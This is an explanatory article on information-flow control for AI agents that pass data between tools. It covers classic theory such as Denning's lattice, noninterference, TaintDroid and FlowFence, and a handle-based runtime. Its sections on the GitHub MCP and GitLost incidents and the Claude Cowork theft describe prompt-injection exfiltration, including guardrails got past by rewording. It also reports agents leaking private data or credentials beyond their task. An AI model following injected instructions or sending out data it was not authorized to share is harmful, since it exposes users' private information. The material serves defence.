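# Information-flow control for data passed between an AI agent's tools

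## Why can a series of permitted tool calls still leak private data?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by calling other software, such as a mailbox, a database or a code repository. Much of its work consists of reading data with one tool and writing with another, and private data can pass from the first to the second even though the agent had permission for both steps. Access control determines who may open a file, while information-flow control restricts where the contents can go afterwards, including through copies, summaries and messages, to keep them from people who should not have them. Computer scientists worked out the theory of information-flow control for conventional software decades ago, and researchers have since adapted it to AI agents.

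### The agent loop and some terms

By itself, a language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer supplies a list of tools, which are functions with names, descriptions and parameters. In the cycle that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the application sends the model the list of tools and the conversation so far. The model replies with either text or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. If the application decides to run the call, it appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model writes its final answer. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to the servers that offer them.

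The application sits between the model and every tool, so it can check each call. But the model's context, the growing conversation, retains data from earlier calls. If the agent opens a file in its second step, the file is still in the context when the model writes an email in the ninth, and the model can copy or paraphrase any part of it into the message. The request to send the email doesn't record which phrases came from the file.

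A source is a tool or resource from which data enters the agent, and a sink is a tool that writes data or sends it somewhere. A target is the specific tool and resource that would receive the data in one transfer, such as the email tool and one address. A label is trusted metadata on a piece of data, meaning that software outside the model assigns it. A sentence in a document claiming that the document is public therefore doesn't change its label. Microsoft's 2026 engineering post *Information-flow control* distinguishes two kinds of label. A confidentiality label specifies who may read the data, either with a word such as "public" or with a list of names. An integrity label shows whether the data comes from a trusted origin. The two vary independently, so an email from a stranger may be both private to its recipient and untrusted. Labels can also name a data class, which is a category such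 as personal information that a given target may accept or refuse.

Prompt injection is an attack on integrity. An attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if they had come from the user. This is possible because, at every turn, the application flattens the conversation into a single string that contains both the user's request and the attacker's text.

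### The GitHub attack

The best-known example involves GitHub, where programmers keep code in public or private repositories. Anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) in a public repository, and anyone can read its pull requests (proposed changes to the code). In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited*, by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, disclosed an attack on agents that use GitHub's official MCP server. The demonstration used Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus, with an account set up to have several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game.

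The attacker files an issue on the Pacman game. Willison's blog note *GitHub MCP Exploited* quotes the text, in which the attacker praises the project, says its author lacks recognition, and asks the reader to fix this by going through the README file of all the author's repositories and adding a chapter. Nothing happens until the account owner asks the agent to look at the open issues, an ordinary request. The agent finds the planted issue, reads the private repositories, and opens a pull request on the Pacman game containing what it found. In the demonstration, this included the name of a private project, the owner's plan to move to South America, and the owner's salary.

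| Tool call | Does the owner's account permit it? | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| List issues in the public repository | Yes | The attacker's text enters the context |
| Read files in the private repositories | Yes | Private data enters the context |
| Open a pull request in the public repository | Yes | Private data leaves for anyone to read |

In Microsoft's retelling of the attack, the data leaks through a public comment. The original attack used a pull request, but the difference doesn't matter because strangers can read either. The tools were genuine and worked as described, and Invariant Labs concluded that the server's code contained no flaw that GitHub could patch. Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each call by default, but many users had already chosen "Always Allow". The attack relied on access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a means of sending data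 out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of these would stop this attack, but a useful coding assistant tends to have all three.

A year later, the same pattern appeared in GitHub's own Agentic Workflows, which run an AI agent automatically when something happens in a repository. Levi's *GitLost* (July 2026) reported an attack by the security firm Noma on a workflow that started whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body, could post a comment in reply, and had read access to the organization's other repositories, including private ones. Noma's researchers wrote an issue posing as a request from a vice-president of sales. After an automation assigned it, the agent fetched the README files of one public and one private repository and posted both in a public comment. The attacker needed no credentials or programming. GitHub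 had guardrails against this, but Levi got past them by varying the wording until the word "Additionally" led the model to reframe its output instead of refusing.

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the researchers say no code fix exists for the flaw. GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available in November 2026, and InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that agents now start with read-only access and that separate jobs do the writing. These protections do not cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs, so much of the safety still depends on whoever configures the workflow. Narrowing write permissions does little to prevent this kind of leak, because in Noma's case it needed only one comment.

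### Permission laundering

Both incidents involved injected instructions, but the same thing can happen without them. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent preparing an executive summary. The agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarizes the two together and emails the result to a distribution list. It is authorized to make each call, but the email sends out salary data that company policy reserves for internal use.

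Jiang and colleagues call this failure permission laundering. The restriction is attached to the spreadsheet, but the summary is new text with no access list of its own, so it reaches the email tool with no record that a restriction ever applied. Transforming the data, or mixing it with harmless material, has in effect given it a permission the original never had. Jiang and colleagues cite ChainFuzzer, a testing project that reported 365 multi-tool vulnerabilities across 19 of 20 real agent applications.

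Access control misses this kind of leak because it does not examine the content being sent. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) describes the check in one agent runtime. When a caller asks to use a tool on a resource, the software looks for a grant, a recorded permission, that is active at that time and matches the caller, tool, resource and required scopes. The text that the agent proposes to send is not part of the check, so two calls from the same agent to the same public repository get the same answer, whether the pull request corrects a typo or publishes a salary. Liu acknowledges that grants for single calls cannot catch sensitive content sent as an ordinary argument to an authorized destination.

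Access control checks whether a caller may use a tool on a resource, while flow control checks whether particular data may go to a particular destination. The second check depends on where the data came from, so labels have to follow the data through the agent. Granting fewer permissions is sometimes enough, since few organizations need an agent that answers strangers' issues to be able to read their private code. It does not work for the executive summary, because the agent needs the spreadsheet to write the summary and the email tool to deliver it. Withdrawing either permission would make the task impossible, even though the policy forbids only one combination of data and destination.

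Some rules check the sequence of calls rather than each call separately. Invariant Labs proposed one that would have prevented the leak in its own attack. Once an agent has accessed one repository, the rule blocks any call in the same session that names another. But it would also stop a programmer from copying a public bug fix into a private project, which discloses nothing, because the rule compares repository names and ignores which way the data moves.

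Even a check on where data is sent can be too coarse to prevent a leak. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, recounts an outside report about Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that runs code in a sealed virtual machine. The machine allowed network traffic only to approved domains, including Anthropic's own, which the product needed to function. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. The agent read other files in the folder and used that key to upload them to the attacker's account on Anthropic's file service. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the domain, and the repaired version also checks whose credentials the request carries. In a later passage on poisoned tool output, Anthropic notes that after such a theft the log shows only a successful, authorized call, which leaves an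 investigator nothing to find.

### Leaks without an attacker

Microsoft describes an office assistant whose user, Alex, asks it to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who is not yet allowed to see them, has written to ask about them out of curiosity. An agent with both messages in its context may try to help by giving Marco the numbers. No attack is involved, and replying to Marco is part of what Alex asked for. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) makes the same point, that data can cross a forbidden boundary even when every tool call matches the user's intent. In a real case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a model uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, which the company attributes to overeagerness.

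It is harder to say how often this happens. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest measurement so far, testing 12 current agents on 936 office tasks across 11 applications such as mail, documents and calendars. Each task lists protected facts and the people who should not learn them, and the researchers verified that an agent could finish the task without disclosing any. In one example, a recruiter asks for a candidate update based on Gmail and Google Docs, and an agent running GPT-6 Astra finds a sensitive background-check record and sends it to the hiring manager. In single runs, the share of tasks with leaks ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework. Running each task five times added 4 to 19 percentage points.

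These rates don't describe everyday office work, because the researchers rewrote the instructions to make leaks more likely. They used ten patterns drawn from verified incidents, such as a request for a briefing that someone could read on its own. No instruction asked for the protected facts, but all of them encouraged the agent to share information generously. Other language models judged what was inappropriate to share, using privacy policies and a fixed list of sensitive attributes. The difference between types of information does seem robust. Agents leaked credit-card information in 17.1% of cases on average and personal preferences in 84.7%. A card number looks secret in any context, but whether a preference or a hotel booking is sensitive depends on who reads it, so a model or filter that watches for secret-looking text will tend to miss such details.

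*CI-Work* (2026), an earlier benchmark of enterprise agents, also found leaks by older models, with violation rates ranging from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. Messages to people outside the company generally leaked less than exchanges within it, so checking only messages that leave the company would miss much of the problem.

### What the defender assumes

A threat model states which parts of a system the defender trusts and what an attacker can do to the rest. In a representative one, Costa and colleagues trust the user's messages and the agent's configuration, which covers the AI model, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions. Trusting the AI model here means assuming that no attacker has tampered with it. It may still misread a request, and they note that such mistakes can do the same sort of damage as an attack.

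The attacker can write to any untrusted place the tools read from, such as a web page, an incoming email or a public issue. The attacker cannot see the exchanges between application and model, but can see the effects of some tool calls. For example, a web search sends its query to outside servers, and the query may show up in a website's visitor statistics, so the search tool is a sink as well as a source. An observer can also learn something from which action an agent took, even if the agent copied no data (an implicit flow).

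Liu assumes a stronger attacker, who can write the tool descriptions and choose the operations and arguments that the agent requests. The attacker cannot forge the caller's identity or corrupt the code that enforces the checks. This assumption is pessimistic but convenient, because if a check holds under it, there is no need to determine whether a bad request came from an injection or an honest mistake.

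Both models assume that the tools are honest. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, instead assume that the attacker has written a tool that behaves as advertised while secretly doing something else. Labels offer little protection against such a tool, since it can send data out by a route that the agent's software does not monitor.

An agent can also leak data by trusting the user's messages. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt's setup steps included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and post them to an outside address, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction had come from the user, so a classifier had no suspicious origin to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented the leak, by keeping the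 credentials file out of the agent's reach and blocking the outbound transfer regardless of who requested it.

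## What does classic information-flow control contribute?

### The confinement problem

Computer scientists were trying to block data transfers, no matter who requested them, long before language models existed. They first worked on this for shared computers, where one person's program could call a service written by somebody else. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to such a service. A customer who gets wrong answers at least has them as evidence, but will generally not notice if the service passes the data to the service's owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

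A service can leak data in many ways. It can write the data to a file in its owner's directory, send it in a message, or hide a few bits in the bill for its work. It can open and close a file in an agreed pattern, which another program can read by testing whether the file is in use. It can also vary how much it computes between disk operations, so that a program running at the same time detects the signal in the machine's changing speed. Lampson called a path of this kind, which nobody designed to carry information, a covert channel.

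A program that may not call any other program cannot leak data, but Lampson judged that rule impractical. A looser rule lets a confined program call other programs, but they must be confined too unless the customer trusts them. For an agent, this means that restricting the model achieves little if the tools it calls can send its data anywhere. Neither rule separates the customer's private data from everything else the program handles.

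### Denning's lattice

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, made that separation by giving every file, variable and user a security class, which works as a label. The model has a flow relation, written A → B, which means that information with label A may flow to a place with label B. It also has a combining operation, written A ⊕ B, which gives the label of anything computed from data labeled A and data labeled B. If a program computes a value from the objects a₁ to aₙ and stores it in b, the following must hold:

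label(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ label(aₙ) → label(b)

Denning derived the properties of the flow relation by considering what happens when data is copied. Every label may flow to itself, since copying a value onto itself discloses nothing. If A → B and B → C, then A → C, because otherwise a program could do in two permitted steps what it may not do in one. If A → B and B → A, data can move freely between the two labels, so the system needs only one of them. These properties make the relation a partial order, in which one label may be above another or the two may be incomparable.

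The combined label A ⊕ B is the join of A and B, the lowest label at or above both. If it could be lower, a program could remove the restrictions on a secret number by adding a public zero to it. It should be no higher than necessary, because if data labeled A and data labeled B may each flow to C, a program can already send both there separately. If the set of labels is finite and includes a lowest label for unrestricted data, the labels form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have both a join and a highest label at or below both.

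Denning's example is a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. A label is a set of these categories, so there are eight labels, from the empty set to all three. Data may flow to a destination if the destination's label contains every category in the data's label. The join of two labels is their union.

| Data | Its label | Destination's label | May it flow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis | {medical} | {medical, financial} | Yes |
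| A bank balance | {financial} | {medical} | No |
| A letter quoting both | {medical} ⊕ {financial} = {medical, financial} | {medical} | No |
| The same letter | {medical, financial} | {medical, financial, criminal} | Yes |
| The office's opening hours | { } | {criminal} | Yes |

Because the flow relation is transitive, Denning's model closes the gap that let the GitHub attack succeed. If every step obeys the relation, so does any sequence of steps, provided that the labels are right and the system catches every flow. The model leaves out matters such as who may run a given piece of code, and Denning says a practical system needs both flow control and access control.

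### Bell-LaPadula and Biba

The best-known rules of this type come from the military, where labels run from unclassified through confidential and secret to top secret. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula set them out in 1973 at MITRE, a research organization that works for the US government. Each running program, or process, has a clearance. It may read only objects labeled at or below that clearance, and write only to objects labeled at or above it.

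The reading rule resembles ordinary access control. The writing rule is less intuitive, because it prevents an officer with a secret clearance from writing to an unclassified file. It is meant to stop a program the officer runs from copying secrets into less classified files, maliciously or by mistake. Denning pointed out that under these rules nobody needs to examine what a process does between reading and writing, because data can pass from a to b only if label(a) → clearance → label(b), which implies label(a) → label(b). Denning also found that the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system, according to its published description, violated the writing rule. It let a process with top secret clearance write to an existing file of a lower class, and so copy a top secret file into an unclassified one.

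Kenneth Biba observed that the machinery that protects confidentiality also protects integrity if the permitted direction of flow is reversed. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) explain in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that confidentiality means keeping information from flowing to the wrong destinations, and integrity means keeping it from flowing in from the wrong sources.

| | Bell-LaPadula | Biba |
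|---|---|---|
| A process may read | Data no more secret than its clearance | Data at least as trustworthy as itself |
| A process may write to | Places at least as secret as its clearance | Places no more trustworthy than itself |
| The rules prevent | Secrets reaching people without clearance | Untrusted data corrupting trusted data |

A system can enforce both confidentiality and integrity by giving each piece of data a label for each. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic arrange these labels in a small lattice in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*. Public, trusted data sits at the bottom and may flow anywhere, while secret, untrusted data, such as a private email from a stranger, sits at the top and may flow almost nowhere. The two properties aren't perfectly symmetric, because a program can damage the integrity of its data without any outside contact, by computing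 the wrong answer, and flow rules don't prevent that.

### Explicit and implicit flows

Bell-LaPadula is coarse, since a process cleared for secrets may not write to a public file even when the text contains none. Labels on individual variables allow finer distinctions, but then the system has to find every route by which one variable can affect another. Denning divided these routes into two types. The assignment `public := secret` is an explicit flow, because it transfers the data directly. An implicit flow arises when a secret determines whether some other statement runs:

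```
public := 0
if secret then public := 1
```

The program sets `public` to 1 if `secret` is true and to 0 if it is false, so anyone who can read `public` knows the secret. Yet the program assigns only constants to `public`, and neither constant is confidential.

A monitor that watches the program as it runs can catch this when `secret` is true. J. S. Fenton designed an abstract machine that keeps a label for the program's current position and raises it whenever the program enters a branch that depends on a secret. The machine can then detect that an assignment made at a high position affects a low variable. When `secret` is false, the program skips the assignment, so the monitor has nothing to check. `public` keeps its low label and its value of 0, which reveals that `secret` is false. To catch this, the monitor would need to account for what the program might have done in the branch it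 did not take. Sabelfeld and Myers consider that infeasible at run time because it means working through every possible path.

Halting the program at the forbidden assignment doesn't solve the problem either. In *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, Myers and Liskov (1997) note that the program halts if the secret is true and continues if it is false, so the failed check reveals the secret. Denning observed that a malicious program could deliberately violate the rules so that its owner could read a number from the log of aborted operations.

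One might instead let the assignment go ahead and raise the label of the variable. Fenton found a program that defeats this too. Here `a` is secret, and `b` and `c` start with low labels:

```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

If `a` is true, the program skips the first assignment, so `c` remains false with a low label. The second test then succeeds, and `b` becomes true, also with a low label. If `a` is false, `c` becomes true and gets a high label, but the second test fails, so `b` stays false and keeps its low label. In both cases `b` ends up equal to `a`, but its label marks it as public.

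The usual remedy is to analyze the program before it runs. A compiler can examine both branches and reject any assignment to a low variable inside a branch that depends on a high one. It can also lower the position's label once the two branches rejoin, since the program reaches the next statement either way. Sabelfeld and Myers explain that this works better than watching a single run because whether a program leaks a secret depends on all its possible runs. The method requires the program's code in advance, with labels that programmers declare or the compiler can infer.

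### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined the guarantee that such mechanisms should provide. They describe a system as a machine to which users issue commands. Let w be any sequence of commands, each with the user who issued it, and let out(w, u) be what user u sees afterwards. Let w∖G be the same sequence after deleting every command from a group of users G. The group G does not interfere with u if, for every w,

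out(w, u) = out(w∖G, u)

In words, u would see exactly the same thing if the members of G had done nothing at all. For a single program with high (secret) and low (public) variables, Chong, in *Language-Based Security*, states a corresponding condition. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be two possible starting memories, and let σ₁′ and σ₂′ be the memories that remain when the program c finishes. The program is noninterfering if, for all of these,

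σ₁ =Low σ₂ and ⟨c, σ₁⟩ ⇓ σ₁′ and ⟨c, σ₂⟩ ⇓ σ₂′ together imply σ₁′ =Low σ₂′

The symbol =Low means that the two memories agree on every low variable, and ⇓ means "finishes with". So if two runs start with the same public values, they must end with the same public values, whatever the secrets were. The two-line program above fails this test because changing `secret` from false to true changes `public` from 0 to 1. The definition compares only starting and final values, so it covers both implicit and explicit flows. But it applies only to runs that finish. A program that loops forever when a secret is true can satisfy it and still reveal the secret to someone waiting for the output. This version of the definition also doesn't cover timing.

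Few practical systems satisfy noninterference, because most reveal something about their secrets in normal use. A login page that rejects a guess reveals that the guess is not the password. A hospital that publishes average recovery times reveals a little about its patients' records. The executive summary in the previous section would violate noninterference if different salaries would have produced a different summary, however carefully the agent wrote it. Compilers that check for noninterference exist, but the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith notes that practical obstacles have kept this kind of analysis from wide use.

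### Declassification and endorsement

Real systems therefore need authorized exceptions. In *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, Cecchetti, Myers and Arden define these exceptions for both kinds of label. Declassification lowers the confidentiality of data, and endorsement treats data as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it. Either one breaks noninterference, which raises the question of what a system that allows them can still guarantee.

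Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed an answer called robust declassification. A system may release secrets, but an attacker must not be able to affect what it releases or whether it releases anything. Myers and Zdancewic later illustrated the idea, together with Andrei Sabelfeld, by a program in which `z` is secret and `x` and `y` are public:

```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

The programmer intends this release, but an attacker who can set `x` decides whether it happens. An attacker who can change `z` may be able to copy another secret into it, which the program will then publish. The declassification is robust only if both variables have high integrity, meaning that the attacker can't influence them. When it is robust, an attacker who interferes with the program learns no more than one who only watches, so a reviewer can check the releases without considering every possible attack.

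Here confidentiality depends on integrity, whereas Bell-LaPadula and Biba treat the two separately. Teaching notes from the University of Oregon give an example in which an attacker overwrites a stored password with another secret and then submits guesses. The password checker is allowed to declassify its yes-or-no answers, but they now concern the wrong secret. The GitHub attack has the same structure, because a stranger's issue influenced which files the agent published. A robust release can still be unwise. For example, a program that publishes the salary list every Friday is robust if no attacker can influence it.

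Strictly applied, the condition would also rule out ordinary password checkers, since an untrusted person's guess affects what the checker reveals. Myers and colleagues therefore allow the program to endorse the guess first. Endorsement has its own risk, which Cecchetti and colleagues show with a sealed-bid auction. The auctioneer endorses Alice's sealed bid so that she can't change it, then broadcasts it still sealed. Bob can't read it, but the earlier rules don't stop him from submitting "Alice's bid plus one". The auctioneer endorses that bid as well and opens both, and Bob wins by the smallest possible margin. Cecchetti and colleagues propose that a system should endorse information only if the person who supplied it could have read it. Bob could not have read the bid he submitted, so the auctioneer would have to refuse it.

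### Labels with several owners

Military systems have a central authority that decides what to declassify. That doesn't suit data from several people who don't trust one another, so Myers and Liskov designed labels that name the data's owners. Each owner lists the readers it permits, and a person may read the data only if they are on every owner's list. For example, the label {hospital: doctor, auditor; insurer: auditor, broker} allows only the auditor to read the data. The join of two labels keeps the owners from both, and if an owner appears in both, it keeps only the readers on both of that owner's lists. A process acting for one owner can loosen that owner's policy but nobody else's.

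Their main example is a medical study in which researchers use a statistics package that neither they nor the patients fully trust. The package has its own private database, which its authors don't want leaked either.

| Data | Label | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| A patient's medical history | {patient: patient, hospital} | Patient and hospital |
| An extract without names, as the package receives it | {researchers: researchers, package} | Researchers and package |
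| The result, computed with the package's own database | {researchers: researchers, package; package: package} | Package only |
| The result after the package withdraws its own policy | {researchers: researchers, package} | Researchers and package |
| The published findings | { } | Anyone |

The package can read the patients' data but cannot declassify it, because it is a reader, not an owner. It can release its own contribution to the result without exposing its whole database. The patients have to trust the program that removes their names and rely on the researchers to publish only when the study is large enough to hide individuals.

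The scheme also depends on accurate labels for the places where data leaves the system. If several people can pick up pages from a printer, the printer's label must name all of them. Myers and Liskov treat creating such an output channel as a sensitive operation and leave it to trusted code. An agent's email tool has the same problem when an address is a distribution list.

### Tracking in running systems

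Phone apps are hard to analyze in advance because many developers release them without source code and deliberately obscure them. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014) describes a modified version of Android that tracks private data while apps run. It uses taint tracking, which carries labels from inputs to everything the program derives from them. Data from the GPS receiver or the address book gets a label as it enters. The system stores 32 bits beside each variable, one for each of up to 32 kinds of private data, and an operation on two values combines their bits. This is the join in a lattice of sets like Denning's. Files on disk and messages between apps also carry labels. When labeled data reaches the network, TaintDroid logs the kind of data, the app and the destination, but doesn't block the transfer.

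In 2010 Enck and colleagues tracked private data through 30 popular apps that used location, camera or microphone data. Fifteen of them sent users' locations to advertising servers, and two thirds of the 30 used private data suspiciously. Two years later 20 of the apps still existed, and a similar fraction of those used private data suspiciously. The tracking slowed a processor-heavy test by 32% and had little noticeable effect on interactive apps. Earlier tools that tracked every machine instruction made programs run 2 to 20 times slower, not counting the slowdown from emulating the machine.

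These results show that runtime tracking can find real leaks with tolerable overhead, but that a label alone doesn't determine whether a transfer is wrong. Campus Technology's *TaintDroid Research Exposes Risks of Mobile Apps* (2010) reports that the researchers judged 37 of the 105 transmissions TaintDroid flagged to be clearly legitimate. A map app, for example, has to send location data to function. Enck and colleagues also acknowledge that an app can evade the system with implicit flows, but argue that doing so would reveal malicious intent and that analysis of the app's code might detect it.

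HiStar, an operating system from Stanford and UCLA, blocks violations of its labels instead of only reporting them. In *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*, Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues describe a system with no superuser and no fully trusted code except the kernel, the core of the operating system. Even the program that logs users in can be untrusted. Stanford Engineering puts the kernel at 17,000 lines, at a time when Linux's had nearly 7 million. Flume, a later research system, brought similar controls to processes on ordinary Linux. Both systems track data at the level of whole processes, so they can confine a program without analyzing its code.

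The drawback of this approach is label creep. For example, a process in Denning's records system might start with an empty label and be allowed to read anything, as long as its label rises to match. Opening a medical file raises its label to {medical}, and then opening a bank statement raises it to {medical, financial}. From then on, the process cannot write even the date to a file labeled {medical}, because the system cannot determine that the date does not depend on the bank statement. Lowering the label would be unsafe for the reasons Fenton's program illustrates. Labels on stored data also rise as processes with high labels write to more files. Sabelfeld and Myers conclude that label creep makes purely dynamic labeling too restrictive for general use.

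For example, *HiStar* points out that a web server that reads Alice's files may need her secrecy tag in its label. If the same process then reads Bob's files, it acquires his tag too, and it can no longer send a page to either of them. HiStar lets a process own a tag so that the tag doesn't restrict it, but then Alice has to trust that process with her files. Designers can limit the problem by dividing a program into small processes that each handle one person's data.

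Finer tracking avoids much of this, but it assumes that software can determine which variable feeds which. In `c := a * b`, both inputs appear in the code, and TaintDroid's interpreter combines their marks as it multiplies. A language model has no such statements to inspect. It computes each word of a tool call from the entire context, using the same arithmetic whether the word repeats a private email or the user's request. The runtime could treat the model as Bell-LaPadula treats a process, and assume that anything it writes may contain anything it has read. Once an agent opened a private email, every later message would then carry that email's label, including one that only confirms a meeting time.

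## How does a runtime authorize a transfer from one tool to another?

A model's output is hard to label because it may draw on anything in the context. Data that never enters the context avoids this problem. If a task only requires copying a file from one tool to another, the agent's runtime (the software that carries out its tool calls) can copy the file itself. The runtime then has an exact record of what will be copied and where it came from, and can check the transfer before performing it.

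### Handles

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to download a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a customer's record in Salesforce, a sales database. In the usual agent loop, the transcript enters the model's context as the result of the first call, and the model writes it out again as an argument of the second. For a two-hour meeting, this could mean processing an extra 50,000 tokens, and the model may make copying mistakes. Copying also loses the record of where the text came from, which a flow check needs.

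A handle avoids both problems. It is an opaque reference, such as `INV_42`, that a model can pass on without seeing the data it refers to. The runtime keeps the data in its own storage, along with metadata such as its source and owner. When the model names the handle in a later call, the runtime can check this metadata before retrieving the data.

Handles of this kind predate language-model agents. *FlowFence* (Fernandes, Paupore and colleagues, 2016) used them to control apps in smart homes. In its main example, an app uses face recognition to unlock the front door and reports over the Internet whether the door is open. The owner doesn't want camera images to leave the house, but an app with permission to use both the camera and the Internet can send them out. FlowFence therefore divides each app into functions that process sensitive data inside sandboxes and ordinary code that connects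 those functions by passing handles between them. A sandbox that opens a handle takes on the handle's label, and its results carry the labels of everything it has read.

Outside a sandbox, a handle reveals nothing about the data's content, type or size, or whether the function that produced the data failed, so code there can't base its next action on the data. This rules out the implicit flows that Fenton's machine failed to stop. Code inside a sandbox can still branch on a secret, but its output carries the secret's label whichever branch it takes.

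Each flow rule in FlowFence pairs a data label with a sink, the destination for that data. Each app declares its rules in a file called a manifest. The camera app's manifest allows camera images to go to the home's display. The door app's manifest requests three flows: camera images to the lock, the door's state to the lock, and the door's state to the Internet. FlowFence automatically approves any flow that both manifests list and asks the owner about the others. No flow appears in both manifests here, so the owner decides on all three of the door app's requests. Neither manifest lists a flow from the camera to the Internet, so a function that tries to upload a picture gets an error. Converting three existing apps to FlowFence took one developer five days and increased their average length from 232 lines of code to 332.

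More recent products use the same method for particular kinds of data. In Anthropic's design, the agent writes a short program that moves data between tools, and the software connecting the agent to those tools can replace personal details with tokens such as `[EMAIL_1]` before the model sees any output. When the program passes the data to another tool, the software restores the real address. Developers can also set fixed rules for where the data may go. Deno, which sells sandboxes for running AI-generated code, handles passwords and access keys in a similar way. It keeps the real key out of the sandbox's environment variables and inserts it only into requests to a host that the developer has approved. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, an agent working this way would have had no cloud credentials to post unless someone had also left them in a file it could read.

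### The checks in a data pipe

Liu's runtime, the Handle-Capability Protocol (HCP), authorizes the transfer itself. In a data pipe, the caller, which may be a user or an agent, asks the runtime to send a handle's content to a target. The runtime checks both the source and the target before moving the content. HCP is a research prototype for MCP-style tools, and Liu says it is not ready for production.

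The caller presents a handle and names the target tool. HCP refuses if the handle belongs to someone else, has expired or has been revoked. It then determines which resource the target tool would actually write to, and looks for a grant that covers this caller, tool and resource. Some actions, such as sending data outside, also need a person's approval. Next, HCP checks that the target declares that it accepts this class of data. It moves the content only if all these checks succeed.

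In pseudocode, with Liu's terms changed to those used here:

```
pipe(caller, handle, tool, arguments):
    item = storage.find(handle)
    if item is missing, expired or revoked:
        refuse("invalid handle")
    if item.owner is not caller:
        refuse("handle access denied")

    resource = provider.resolve(tool, arguments)
    if no active grant matches (caller, tool, resource, scopes):
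        refuse("missing grant")
    if tool is high-risk and nobody has approved this call:
        wait for approval

    if item.data_class is not in tool.accepted_classes:
        refuse("data class not accepted")

    tool.write(resource, item.content)
    record the transfer
```

Here `refuse` records the reason in the audit log and stops the transfer. The audit entry for a pipe links the source handle to the target tool, so an investigator can see which stored item the caller tried to move. That would help in cases like the theft from Claude Cowork, where the log recorded only a successful call.

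In HCP, the provider, which is the software behind the tool, resolves the resource because a name supplied by the caller can be misleading. Older versions of MCP's reference file server, for example, could give access to unintended files if their path began with the same characters as an allowed directory. Permission for a folder called `reports`, for instance, might also have opened one called `reports-private`. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates this flaw as high severity. Liu's tests include an attack of this type, in which Bob has a grant for a resource with a name similar to Alice's private one and asks for hers.

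HCP checks for a grant before it checks for approval, because approval cannot replace a grant. If a person clicks "allow" but no grant covers the resource, HCP refuses the call. A high-risk call that is covered by a grant still waits until someone approves it. The grant requirement matters most for users who have chosen "Always Allow", as many had in the GitHub case.

### One spreadsheet and two targets

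Suppose an agent has a handle to a spreadsheet of customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers, which carries the data class "personal information". The user wants the details added to Salesforce, but the agent also tries to post them in a team chat channel. The agent has a grant for both tools, and the user has approved both calls.

| Check | Transfer to the chat channel | Transfer to Salesforce |
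|---|---|---|
| Is the handle valid, and does the agent own it? | Yes | Yes |
| Which resource would receive the data? | The sales team's channel | The customer records |
| Does a grant cover it? | Yes | Yes |
| Has the user approved? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the target accept personal information? | No | Yes |
| Result | HCP refuses and logs the reason | HCP writes the data |

The two outcomes differ only because the data class differs. The agent can still use its grant to post other data in the channel, such as the number of records it imported.

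The last comparison is a simple form of Denning's flow relation. Liu describes it as weaker than full information-flow control because HCP checks transfers but not what happens inside a tool. It also depends on correct labels. If nobody has labeled the spreadsheet as personal information, the chat channel will receive it.

The check depends just as much on the target's declaration. HCP's threat model treats providers as only partly trusted, yet the prototype can't verify what their manifests declare. A tool that falsely declares that it accepts personal information would pass the check and receive the data. Liu says a real deployment would need signed manifests or another way to establish trust in them.

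On the source side, HCP checks only who owns the handle and whether it is still valid, while the target determines which classes may arrive. The spreadsheet's owner therefore can't use this check to permit Salesforce but exclude another database that also accepts personal information. FlowFence can make that distinction because its rules name both the data and the sink. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) does so by storing the permitted destinations with each handle, along with the caller, session, expiry time and object version.

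A refusal can disclose some information. An agent that fails the data-class check learns that the file contains personal information, even if it hasn't read the file. FlowFence hides such failures from code outside the sandbox. This makes programs harder to debug, so Fernandes and colleagues added a switch that turns the protection off during development. Explaining a refusal to an agent is more useful than hiding it, because the agent can then look for a permitted way to finish the task.

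### Changes after the check

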